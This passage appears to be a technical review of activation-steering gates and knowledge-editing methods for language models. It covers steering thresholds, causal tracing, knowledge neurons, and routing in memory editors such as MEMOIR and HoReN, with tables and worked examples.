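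A separate test on the toxicity prompts avoids this problem. It compares four versions of CLABS on Gemma, each tuned to steer half of the tokens:

| Version | Toxicity reduction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant probability | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 9.8 ± 0.7 |
| Running average only | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 9.0 ± 0.5 |
| Current error only | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 8.9 ± 0.4 |
| Both | 0.24 ± 0.02 | 8.6 ± 0.2 |

Without steering, perplexity was 8.4. The full controller reduced toxicity twice as much as steering with a constant probability and raised perplexity less, so the choice of tokens matters at a matched budget. Most of the benefit came from responding to the current error. Adding memory increased the reduction in toxicity by 0.03, which is not much larger than the variation between runs.

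### Reacting too late

A gate that monitors generated text can respond only after something has gone wrong. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, measured the effect of this delay on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their method selects attention heads with probes, as ITI does, and then follows three steps:

1. After each token, average the probes' estimates of the probability that the answer is going wrong.
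2. If the average exceeds a threshold, delete the last 10 tokens.
3. Generate them again with steering, which stays on for the rest of the answer. Its strength is proportional to the estimated probability.

The table uses the same two TruthfulQA metrics as for SADI: the combined score for truth and informativeness, and the share of questions where the model ranks the true answer first.

| Method | Written answers (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
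|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.50 | 33.41 |
| Constant steering | 76.11 | 38.31 |
| Decision from the question alone | 72.55 | 41.86 |
| Decision during the answer, no backtracking | 62.11 | 35.01 |
| Decision during the answer, with backtracking | 80.56 | 48.71 |

Without backtracking, the written answers were worse than with no steering. Deciding from the question alone uses less information but allows steering from the first token, and it scored 10 points higher. In this case, acting early mattered more than having seen part of the answer. TruthfulQA answers tend to be short, so going back 10 tokens can replace much of an answer. That may not be far enough for a long argument that went wrong several paragraphs earlier.

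An application that shows each token as soon as the model writes it may display words that backtracking later deletes. To prevent this, the application would have to hold back the last 10 tokens.

Research on recovery from steering helps explain why late intervention fails. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain something while steering them towards an unrelated topic. Llama-3.3-70B broke off, started again and gave a better answer in 3.8% of its responses, while the steering was still on. The four smaller models did so in less than 1% of responses.

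In another test, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, and the model corrected itself only 7% to 13.5% of the time. An answer that starts off topic therefore tends to stay off topic even without steering. A gate's score reflects the earlier text as well as the current steering, so the score may stay poor after a useful intervention has begun.

Recovery could also cause a controller such as CLABS to steer when it shouldn't. If the model resists steering and returns to the user's question, its alignment with the steering target falls. CLABS would count this as an error and steer more often, whether the intervention was harmful or useful. This is an inference, since McKenzie and colleagues steered at every token and did not use a gate that responds to alignment.

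### Inputs unlike the calibration data

Suppose alignment is normally distributed and CFP's threshold selects the lowest 20% of tokens. If new prompts raise average alignment by one standard deviation, the same threshold selects about 3% of tokens. If they lower average alignment by the same amount, the threshold selects 56%. Such a shift could come from a new topic or writing style unrelated to the target behaviour.

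A gate can still work on data it was not trained on. Cheng and colleagues applied the probes and steering directions from TruthfulQA to two other sets of multiple-choice factual questions. The score rose from 49.54% to 59.25% on Natural Questions and from 61.22% to 67.55% on TriviaQA. But these questions resemble the training task, so the results are little evidence of how the gate would behave on creative writing or code.

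On TruthfulQA, thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 gave similar results, while 0.6 sharply lowered the score for written answers. A higher threshold makes the gate intervene less often, so missed interventions are a more likely cause of the drop than excessive intervention, which Cheng and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation.

Other studies found that the best threshold can depend on the dataset. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) steers models out of repetitive reasoning. Low thresholds caused frequent interventions that could disrupt correct reasoning, while high ones could miss persistent loops. The paper therefore used a compromise threshold that was not the best for any single dataset.

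Thresholds may also fail to carry over between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a gate for steering that makes models abstain from answering. The gate had to keep at least 80% of the added abstentions on one group of questions while avoiding at least half of the unwanted effect on another group. In Qwen, this worked with thresholds between the 85th and 95th percentiles of the second group's scores. In LLaMA, every threshold that kept 80% of the added abstentions also kept more than half of the unwanted effect. Recalibration can't fix this because the score separates the two groups too poorly. Gemma also failed, but the unwanted effect totaled only about five of 644 questions, so that result depends on one or two answers.

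Not every gate is this sensitive. Nelwan and Wicaksono also built a gate that decides how many layers to steer for each prompt. Its average gain was 20.8 percentage points, and changing five of its six settings one at a time moved that gain by at most 0.2 points. Changing the sixth, a limit on the number of layers, moved it by 6.3 points. All the tests used the same tasks, so they show that the gate tolerates imprecise tuning but not whether it can handle unfamiliar inputs.

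If the problem is only a shift in scores, developers can recalibrate the threshold without labelled answers. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) does this for a gate that steers at high-entropy tokens in mathematics problems. For each new model and dataset, the method generates solutions without steering, counts the tokens above each candidate threshold, and picks the threshold that best reproduces the original model's pattern of steered tokens per solution. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chosen thresholds selected 1.1% of tokens on MATH-500 and 3.9% on GSM8K, but a similar number of tokens per solution. The method needs a collection of prompts from the new source before deployment, so it can't correct the threshold for a single unusual prompt.

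## Do the best places to edit a fact depend on how it is asked?

A steering method can choose a new site for every prompt or token, but a method that edits a model's weights must choose its sites when it writes the new fact. People may later ask about that fact in many different words. If each wording uses different neurons, an edit made for one wording may have no effect on the others.

### How causal tracing locates a fact

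Researchers usually treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes locating such knowledge as a standard first step before editing it. ROME, an editor that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses causal tracing for this step. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe the procedure:

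1. Run the model on the prompt, and record its internal states and the probability of the correct answer.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, so that the model can no longer tell what the subject is.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and a few neighbouring layers, put back the MLP states recorded in the first run.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that the third run recovers:

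effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

For the Space Needle, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring the MLP states around some layer raised it to 0.462, the effect at that layer would be 0.5.

The MLP effect, averaged over many facts, is largest at the last token of the subject in the early-to-middle layers. ROME therefore edits the same layer in that region for every fact, by default layer 6 of the 28 in GPT-J.

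*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) describes how ROME edits a fact. ROME treats the MLP's second weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key k into a value v = Wk. The key (the MLP's activations at the last subject token) identifies the subject, and the value represents what the model recalls about it. ROME searches for a new value v* that makes the model give the new answer, then adds a change Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v*.

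MEMIT, which followed ROME, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over a band of neighbouring layers. In each layer the change is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of the edited facts, and R holds the differences between the values they should produce and the values they produce now. C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text and limits how much the edit changes what the layer already stores. In a band of four layers, the first makes a quarter of the required change, the second makes a third of what remains, the third makes half of what remains after that, and the fourth makes the rest. The method edits the same layers for every fact, although the keys and values differ.

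### Does tracing show which layer to edit?

A default layer based on averages might be a poor choice for some facts. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that many had their largest tracing effect outside the early-to-middle layers, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should edit each fact better at the layers where that fact's tracing effect is high.

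Hase and colleagues edited every fact at nine layers. They measured success with the rewrite score, the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

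These percentages are hard to interpret because ROME had little room to improve. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28. Most of the variance that "layer" explains therefore probably comes from the poor results there. Choosing the best layer for each fact, instead of always using layer 6, could raise the average by at most one percentage point. Hase and colleagues report that the lack of a relationship also held for other success measures, editors, models and datasets, so ROME's high scores are unlikely to fully explain it.

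They then changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely. In one version, the editor had to make the model give the true answer despite noise added to the subject. Tracing results were related to editing success in that version, but editing an early-to-middle layer for every fact still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. Tracing may identify where the model recalls a fact, but an editor can override that recall by changing a different layer, because a change in one layer carries forward to all later ones.

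A 2026 result seems to contradict this. Park and Jo studied masked diffusion models, which start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each blank. They edited four adjacent layers at a time, moving the band through each model, and compared editing success with the tracing effect. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and 0.33 in Dream (7 billion). In Dream, the tracing effect fell after the early-to-middle layers, but editing still worked well in much later layers.

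Even the 0.98 correlation is compatible with the near-zero correlations in GPT-J, because Park and Jo compared averages across layers, while Hase and colleagues also compared facts at the same layer. If tracing and editing effects both peak at layer 5 on average, a fact whose tracing effect peaks at layer 15 may still respond best to an edit at layer 5. A high correlation between the averages would then support using layer 5 for all facts, but not choosing a separate layer for each fact.

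Park and Jo chose which layers to edit in each model by testing edits directly. They chose layers 4 to 7 in both diffusion models, 1 to 4 in LLaMA-3-8B and 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B, so layers that work in one model may not be the best in another. The best token to edit can also differ from the one where tracing peaks. In DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model, tracing peaked at the first token of the subject, but edits succeeded 91% of the time at the last subject token and 62% at the first.

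A well-chosen site doesn't guarantee that an edit works. Edits succeeded in 92% of cases in LLaDA and 98% in LLaMA-3 when the new answer was one token long, but in 27% and 89% when it was four tokens long. The editor had prepared LLaDA only for an answer in which every token was still blank, but the model fills in a long answer step by step. In a test on answers of two to four tokens, revealing one correct token made the model get at least one of the others wrong in 33% to 53% of the cases that had worked with all blanks. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers in computing the edit, success on four-token answers rose from 27% to 73% with the same layers edited.

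### Different neurons for different wordings

An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so the important ones may vary with the wording of a question even if the same layer works for every wording. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested the assumption that a fact is stored in a few "knowledge neurons", which should be the same however someone asks about it.

They first used a method that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2022. It raises one MLP neuron's activation from zero to its actual value w̄ in m = 20 steps, and measures at each step how sensitive the probability P of the correct answer is to that activation:

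attribution = w̄ · (1/m) · Σ ∂P/∂w, with the slope taken at w = (k/m) · w̄ for k = 1, …, m

If the actual value is 2 and the average slope is 0.1, the attribution is 0.2. This approximates how much the probability would fall if the neuron alone dropped to zero. Neurons with an attribution above a threshold count as knowledge neurons for that wording.

The consistency score of a fact is the number of neurons that appear for more than one wording, divided by the number that appear for any wording. In this invented example, each fact has three wordings:

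| | Fact A | Fact B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons for wording 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Neurons for wording 2 | 1, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 5, 6, 7 |
| Neurons for wording 3 | 1, 2, 8, 9 | 8, 9, 10, 11 |
| Consistency score | 2/9 = 0.22 | 1/11 = 0.09 |

Chen and colleagues call a fact consistent if its score is above 0.1, so fact A counts as consistent and fact B does not. The score is lenient because a neuron counts towards it after appearing for only two wordings. A stricter score that counted only neurons appearing for every wording would be 0.11 for fact A and zero for fact B.

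They applied this test to 27,610 facts, with about nine wordings per relation, and repeated it with two other ways of finding the neurons. Under all three methods, 42% of the facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in LLaMA3-8B. The cutoff of 0.1 is arbitrary, but a threshold computed from the data gave a similar figure of 70% in LLaMA3-8B. Even the consistent facts don't have a stable set of neurons. Their average score in LLaMA3-8B was only 0.16 to 0.19, compared with 0.03 for inconsistent facts.

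Chen and colleagues also tested whether the neurons found for a wording matter most for that wording. Suppressing or strengthening them changed the answer's probability more than doing the same to neurons found for other wordings, particularly for inconsistent facts. Some of this difference is expected, because the method selects neurons for their effect on that wording.

Attention seems to influence which neurons become active. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the strongest attention scores, activations fell sharply in the knowledge neurons found for the current wording but hardly changed in those found for other wordings. They conclude that knowledge neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects among them. They call this "query localization".

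### The dilemma for a fixed set of neurons

Erasing neurons tests this idea more directly. Chen and colleagues set the weights of the selected neurons to zero, which should make the model lose the fact. They erased either the neurons for one wording or the union of the neurons for all wordings. A third version used an averaged score, explained below. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B:

| Facts | Neurons erased | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Rise in perplexity |
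|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Consistent | Union | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Consistent | Averaged score | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 2% |
| Inconsistent | One wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | Union | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent | Averaged score | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons found for one wording almost never affected the others. Erasing the union raised generalization from 0.04 to 0.40, but locality fell from 0.90 to 0.50 and perplexity more than doubled. (The paper's text gives the starting locality as 0.80, but its table has 0.90.)

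A small fixed set of neurons therefore works only for the wording that produced it. Covering every wording takes a set several times larger, because the individual sets barely overlap, and editing it causes damage because many of its neurons are also used for other facts or ordinary language. Consistent facts avoid most of this damage because their sets overlap more. Replacing facts instead of erasing them gave the same pattern. For inconsistent facts, generalization rose from 0.08 to 0.33, but perplexity rose by 93%.

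Reliability is low in every row. Even on the wording used to select the neurons, erasure succeeded only about a third of the time, so those neurons cannot be all that the model uses to recall the fact.

Averaging the scores partly solves this problem. For each neuron, Chen and colleagues take the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its scores over all wordings, then compute 0.7μ − 0.3σ. With four wordings, a neuron that scores 0.5 every time gets 0.35. One that scores 1 for a single wording and 0 for the rest gets about 0.05. The editor keeps neurons whose result is more than 0.3 times the highest one, so it would keep the first neuron and drop the second.

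Erasing these neurons gave a generalization of 0.30 on inconsistent facts, with locality at 0.88 and only a 9% rise in perplexity. A fixed set can therefore do much better than either extreme if the editor chooses it using several wordings. However, the generalization test seems to use the same wordings used to compute the scores, so success on a new wording could be lower.

### Is the localization method at fault?

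The neurons might differ between wordings because the fact has no fixed location, or because the methods find its location unreliably. Chen and colleagues used three methods partly to rule out the second explanation. All three agreed on 77% of facts in LLaMA3-8B, compared with the roughly 59% expected if each method had classed facts as inconsistent independently. But all three are variants of the same gradient technique, so they may share errors.

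Noise could give a fact a score low enough to count as inconsistent even if its location never changed. As a rough calculation, suppose a fact always uses the same 10 neurons, but for each wording the method finds a random 5 of them plus 15 irrelevant ones. Two wordings would share about 2.5 of the 37.5 distinct neurons found, giving a score of 0.07. With nine wordings, nearly all of the 10 real neurons would appear more than once, but the method would also have collected 135 irrelevant ones, so the score would still be about 0.07.

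The averaged score also fits this explanation, since averaging is a common way to reduce noise. Chen and colleagues found neurons whose removal affected many wordings. If each wording used a separate set of neurons, requiring a high score across wordings should have left few that matter.

However, noise of this kind doesn't explain the erasure results. If the five selected neurons were really used for every wording, erasing them should affect the answer about as much for the other wordings as for the one used to select them. In the experiment, reliability was 0.34 and generalization was 0.04, so erasing the neurons affected the answer almost only for the wording used to select them.

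Another possibility is that the method finds neurons that influence the answer without storing the fact. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reran the method of Dai and colleagues on 20 prompts in one layer. Eight neurons ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the correct answers were as varied as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. According to the paper, this happens because these neurons make function words such as "the" more likely. The sample is small, and the method scores one neuron at a time, so the scores may not predict the effect of removing 20 together. But the result shows that a high consistency score would not prove that neurons store a fact either, since neurons that appear for every prompt also appear for every wording of the same fact.

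Two other papers from 2026 are relevant, though neither repeats Chen and colleagues' comparison of rewordings. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for neurons that respond to a particular person or place. It ranked neurons by how stable they were across prompts about the same subject, and the ones it found stayed stable across alternative names, acronyms, misspellings and languages. The effect was clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the six other models. These neurons identify the subject rather than encode a particular fact about it. A model may therefore recognize the subject at a stable site while the neurons that retrieve the answer vary with the question.

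*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) gives evidence of this kind of variation at a larger scale. It tested 230 facts in several tasks and located distinct parameters for the same fact in different tasks. Facts that a model learned in one task also often failed to transfer to another. But changing the task changes much more than rewording a question does, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of rewording.

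A fairly simple control could separate noise from true dependence on wording. Researchers could add an irrelevant sentence before an unchanged question, locate the neurons again and compute the consistency score. If the score was also around 0.03, the low scores between wordings would be weak evidence about how the model stores facts. Even if the neurons store nothing, the erasure results still matter for choosing a site, because they show that an edit to those neurons rarely carries over to other wordings.

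The same results are weaker evidence about whole layers, because two wordings can use different neurons in the same layer, and MEMIT can change the layer's entire second weight matrix. In Park and Jo's tests, edits at a fixed band of layers in LLaDA worked on 91% of the original prompts and 56% of the rewordings. That is a considerable loss, but far less than the near-total failure with individual neurons.

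### Choosing new sites for each edit

An editor can also choose its sites separately for each fact. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, do this for MLP neurons with a method called FiNE. For each token of the current answer, it scores every neuron by

c = activation × effect on the token's logit

Here, the activation is the neuron's value at the last token of the prompt, and the effect is how much one unit of activation would raise the token's logit if it went straight to the output. Like the score in COMPASS, this score ignores what later layers do with the signal. FiNE selects the highest-scoring neurons from any layer except the last few, which it skips to protect fluency. It then learns a small change to each selected neuron's output vector that makes the model give the new answer.

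The table shows results for GPT-J on invented changes to facts. KN is an editor based on the knowledge neurons of Dai and colleagues. The first three columns are percentages. Lower fluency means more repetitive text.

| Method | New answer given | Subject under another name | Other facts about the subject preserved | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.5 | 21.7 | – | 612.3 |
| KN | 18.1 | 17.9 | 80.2 | 580.0 |
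| ROME | 99.2 | 74.1 | 37.4 | 600.0 |
| MEMIT | 99.5 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 591.6 |
| FiNE | 99.8 | 90.6 | 84.2 | 545.7 |

FiNE preserved other facts about the subject much better than ROME and MEMIT. Pan and colleagues give the example of changing the next host city of the Olympic Games. After an edit by ROME or MEMIT, the model can wrongly answer with the new city when asked how often the Games take place. One likely reason is that the key in ROME and MEMIT mainly identifies the subject, so other questions about that subject can trigger the same change. This problem weighs heavily in the benchmark's locality scores because fewer than 1% of its locality questions concern a different subject.

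FiNE found its neurons from one prompt, yet 90.6% of the edits also worked when the question used another name for the subject. This is evidence against the strongest form of wording dependence, although changing the name alters a question less than rewording the whole sentence. KN did no better than the unedited model, so choosing neurons for each fact isn't enough by itself. FiNE, KN and ROME differ in how they change the weights, so the comparison can't show how much of FiNE's advantage comes from its choice of neurons. The model edited with FiNE also produced more repetitive text.

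In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) choose whole layers for each edit in models that answer questions about images. At every layer, they turn the hidden state at the last prompt token into next-token probabilities, once before the MLP and once after it. A layer's score is how much its MLP raises the log-probability of the desired new answer. If that probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. They then edit the highest-scoring layers in the second half of the network. Selecting the layers takes one forward pass, while causal tracing took more than six minutes per example on one of their models.

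Their comparison of ways to choose the layers gave mixed results:

| Score (%) | Last three layers | Causal tracing | Chosen for each edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 94.77 | 95.22 | 96.00 |
| Generality (rewordings) | 93.09 | 93.33 | 91.09 |
| Locality (text questions) | 96.43 | 96.78 | 95.90 |
| Related questions about the image | 70.90 | 75.01 | 76.25 |
| Unrelated questions about the image | 19.83 | 17.43 | 19.66 |

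Choosing layers for each edit gave the best reliability and the best results on questions that follow logically from the edit, but the worst results of the three on rewordings and unrelated text questions. The layers may suit the wording of the edit too closely, but the differences are only 1 to 2 points and the paper gives no error bars. The table's caption names Gemma3, but its figures for the last three layers are identical to those for InternVL3.5 in another of the paper's tables, so it is unclear which model the table describes.

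Gu and colleagues don't state whether causal tracing chose one set of layers for all edits or a new set for each. They argue that it takes so much computation that editors have to use static locations, which suggests a fixed set. If so, the comparison changes both the score used to choose layers and whether the choice adapts to each edit, so it can't show how much adapting helps. Comparing their method with a version that averages its score over many edits and uses the best layers for all of them would isolate that effect.

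FiNE and the method of Gu and colleagues both select sites for each edit, not for each query. After the edit, the changed weights stay in the same neurons or layers however a question about the fact is worded. Gu and colleagues add a gate that can switch the change off for an unrelated question, but it cannot move the change to another layer for a new wording. Their layer score couldn't be used to pick a layer for each question either, because it requires the correct answer, which is available when the edit is made but not when a new question arrives.

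## How does an edited model decide which stored edit applies to a query?

An editor with an added memory, such as MEMOIR, uses a router to determine which stored edit, if any, applies to each new query. Unlike the layer score from Gu and colleagues, the router doesn't need the correct answer.

### Why editors add a memory

Rewriting the original weights works for a few facts but fails as edits accumulate. In their tests of MEMOIR, Wang and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct one fact at a time, using short factual questions from the ZsRE dataset, and scored each method by its average reliability, generalization and locality. MEMIT scored 0.98 after one edit, 0.69 after 10 and 0.02 after 100, though editing one fact at a time puts it at a disadvantage because it is designed to write many facts in one batch. AlphaEdit, a later method that avoids weight changes affecting a sample of existing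 facts, scored 0.88 after 100 edits, 0.72 after 1,000 and 0.01 after 7,000. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) point out in *HoReN* that AlphaEdit's sample is fixed, so it doesn't protect facts added later.

With a separate memory, the original computation stays available, and the system falls back on it whenever the router finds no match. Three early editors of this kind used different routing rules:

- **SERAC** (2022) trains a classifier to judge whether a query falls within the scope of an edit. If it does, a separate model produces the answer.
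- **GRACE** (2023) stores a key for each edit, which is the hidden state that the edited question produced at one layer. Each key has a radius and a replacement state. If a query's hidden state falls within the radius, GRACE swaps in the replacement.
- **WISE** (2024) writes its edits into a copy W′ of one MLP weight matrix W. For an activation a, the router computes the length of a(W′ − W), which is how far the copy would move the layer's output. If this exceeds a threshold, the copy replaces the original matrix.

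### How MEMOIR selects memory columns

MEMOIR, from June 2025, selects individual units of its memory, much as GAPS selects individual neurons. The memory has the same shape as one MLP weight matrix, so in Llama-3 it has 14,336 columns, one for each MLP neuron in the layer. MEMOIR stores an edit in four steps:

1. Average each neuron's activation over the tokens of the question, then subtract its average on 100 unrelated questions. This keeps neurons that are active on every prompt from dominating.
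2. Mark the k neurons with the highest results. In Llama-3, k is 4,096.
3. Shuffle the marks with a fixed permutation, the same for every prompt. The result is the edit's mask M.
4. Train only the marked columns to produce the new answer, and store M.

The edited layer then computes

output = W₀a + W_m(M ⊙ a)

where a holds the activations, W₀ is the original matrix and W_m is the memory. For a new query, MEMOIR computes a mask in the same way and compares it with every stored mask:

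overlap = (number of columns marked in both masks) / k

If the highest overlap reaches a threshold (0.4 for Llama-3), MEMOIR activates the columns in the best match's stored mask. Otherwise the whole memory stays off.

For example, suppose the memory has 20 columns, k is 5 and the threshold is 0.6. Edit A changes the host of the last Summer Olympics and has the mask {2, 5, 9, 14, 17}. Edit B changes the head of a company and has the mask {1, 5, 8, 12, 20}.

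| Query | Its mask | Overlap with A | Overlap with B | Active columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording of A | 2, 5, 9, 14, 17 | 1.0 | 0.2 | A's |
| Close rewording of A | 2, 5, 9, 14, 19 | 0.8 | 0.2 | A's |
| Loose rewording of A | 2, 5, 11, 16, 19 | 0.4 | 0.2 | None (wrong) |
| How often the Olympics take place | 2, 5, 9, 13, 18 | 0.6 | 0.2 | A's (wrong) |
| Unrelated question | 3, 8, 12, 16, 18 | 0 | 0.4 | None |

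For the close rewording, MEMOIR activates column 17, which holds part of edit A, but not column 19, which is in the query's own mask. Wang and colleagues tested a version that always used the query's own mask and never switched the memory off. After 1,000 edits, reliability was still 0.94, but generalization fell from 0.85 to 0.77 and locality from 1.00 to 0.68.

The edits share storage. Each mask covers 29% of the columns, so at most three edits could avoid sharing columns. If edits used all columns equally, after 1,000 edits each column would hold part of about 286 of them. The permutation reduces the damage from this sharing by moving updates away from the most active neurons. Reliability was 0.94 with the permutation and 0.87 without it. The permutation doesn't affect routing, because shuffling two masks in the same way leaves their overlap unchanged.

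Two random masks of this size would share about 29% of their columns, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so an overlap of 40% is very unlikely to arise by chance. Such an overlap indicates that two prompts produce similar activations, but they don't necessarily have the same meaning.

These are the results on ZsRE with Llama-3, given as reliability / generalization / locality:

| Edits | MEMOIR | GRACE | WISE | AlphaEdit |
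|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.46 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.89 / 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.97 / 0.89 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.42 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 0.74 / 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.85 / 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.96 / 0.89 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.39 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.60 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 0.79 / 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 / 0.85 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.66 / 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.77 / 0.56 |
| 7,000 | 0.92 / 0.85 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.31 / 1.00 | 0.59 / 0.57 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.00 |
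| 15,000 | 0.87 / 0.78 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.28 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.41 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.00 |

MEMOIR's reliability falls from 1.00 to 0.87, probably almost entirely because edits overwrite one another in shared columns. Routing is an unlikely cause because the layers before the memory never change, so an edited question always produces the exact mask that MEMOIR stored for it. Between 10 and 15,000 edits, generalization fell by about as much as reliability (0.11 and 0.10), so there is little sign that MEMOIR became worse at recognizing rewordings.

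The rewordings in ZsRE are mild, for example "Which station aired" instead of "What network aired". Wang and colleagues also ran a harder test on GPT-J. They edited 75 machine-written descriptions of people and other subjects into the model, then checked whether it assigned sufficiently high probability to real Wikipedia text about the same subjects. MEMOIR's reliability was 0.99, but it passed this check only 38% of the time, compared with 21% for the unedited model.

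### Missed rewordings and false matches

Generalization drops when a router misses an edit that applies, as with the loose rewording in the example. Locality drops when it activates an edit that doesn't apply, as with the question about how often the Olympics take place. No threshold handles all five queries correctly. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch the loose rewording, but edit B would then fire on the unrelated question. Raising it to 0.8 would prevent the false match but still miss the loose rewording.

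*REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples from earlier editors. After an edit about the family of the beetle genus Platypatrobus, the model answered "Yemen" to a reworded question about it. After another edit set the launch year of an athletics competition to 2006, the model also answered "2006" when asked for the release date of a television season.

The "Yemen" answer could also mean that the router matched the query to the wrong edit. Changing the threshold may not fix this error, because the wrong edit can score higher than the right one.

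Locality scores near 1.00 partly reflect easy tests. In one ZsRE example, the edit concerns the network that aired a programme, and the unrelated question is about when the English version of Dragon Ball Super comes out. Questions about the edited subject are harder. Wang and colleagues tested MEMOIR on RippleEdits, where one edit changes the country associated with the Academy Award for Best Picture and another question is about an award that it won. After 100 edits, MEMOIR scored 0.59 on such questions, the highest of the editors compared. The paper doesn't report the unedited model's score, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall the edits caused.

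False matches also matter more in deployment than in these benchmarks, which usually include one unrelated question per edit. Suppose 1% of queries concern an edit, and a router activates the memory for 90% of those and 2% of all other queries. Out of 10,000 queries, it would activate the memory correctly 90 times and wrongly 198 times.

### HoReN and the routing of reworded questions

Fang and colleagues argue that, as edits accumulate, the main bottleneck for editors with a memory is recognizing reworded questions. GRACE fits this account well, with a reliability of 0.99 but a generalization of only 0.28 after 15,000 edits. WISE fits it less well because its reliability (0.43) and generalization (0.41) are almost the same, so most of its failures already occur on the exact wording of the edit.

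HoReN, from May 2026, keeps GRACE's list of keys and gives each edit its own value vector, so a new edit doesn't overwrite an old one. For most models, the key is the average hidden state over the last 60% of the prompt's tokens, scaled to length 1. Scaling removes differences in magnitude, which Fang and colleagues attribute largely to features such as the prompt's length and surface form. HoReN then compares a query q with the keys K in three steps:

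1. Compute a weight for every key: p = softmax(20 · qKᵀ). The weights add up to 1, and the most similar keys get most of the weight.
2. Average the keys with these weights and scale the result to length 1. Call it q_new.
3. Move the query slightly towards this average: q′ = 0.9q + 0.1q_new, again scaled to length 1.

If the cosine similarity between q′ and the closest key exceeds a threshold, HoReN adds that key's value vector to the layer's output at the last token of the prompt. The threshold is 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B, so it doesn't carry over between model families.

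The idea comes from Hopfield networks, which recover a stored pattern from an imperfect copy by moving the copy towards the pattern. Suppose a reworded question has a similarity of 0.84 with the right key, and that key gets almost all the weight. The update raises the similarity to 0.87, which is enough for a match. An unrelated query should spread its weight over many keys, so the update should move it less towards any one of them.

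Fang and colleagues tested the parts separately on Llama-3.1-8B after 1,000 ZsRE edits:

| Matching rule | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between unscaled states, as in GRACE | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Cosine similarity with one refinement | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The jump from 0.33 to 0.93 is surprisingly large for such a small update. When one key dominates, the update is equivalent to lowering the threshold from 0.85 to about 0.82, and it can turn the query by at most about 6 degrees. Many rewordings must therefore have been just below the threshold. Fang and colleagues kept the threshold constant in this comparison, so a plain cosine rule with a lower threshold might achieve much of the gain.

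### Why HoReN refines a query only once

Repeating the update would eventually pull unrelated queries towards the stored keys too. If one key dominates, a query that starts at a similarity of 0.60 reaches 0.66 after one update, 0.77 after three and 0.87 after six, which is above the threshold for Llama-3.1.

Fang and colleagues prove a related result for the standard Hopfield update, which replaces the query entirely:

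T(q) = softmax(β · qKᵀ)K

where β controls how strongly the most similar keys dominate. Each update lowers an energy function by at least half the squared distance that the query moves. The energy cannot fall forever, so the updates shrink and the query settles at a fixed point, where T(q) = q. That point is always a weighted average of stored keys, even if the original query had nothing to do with any edit.

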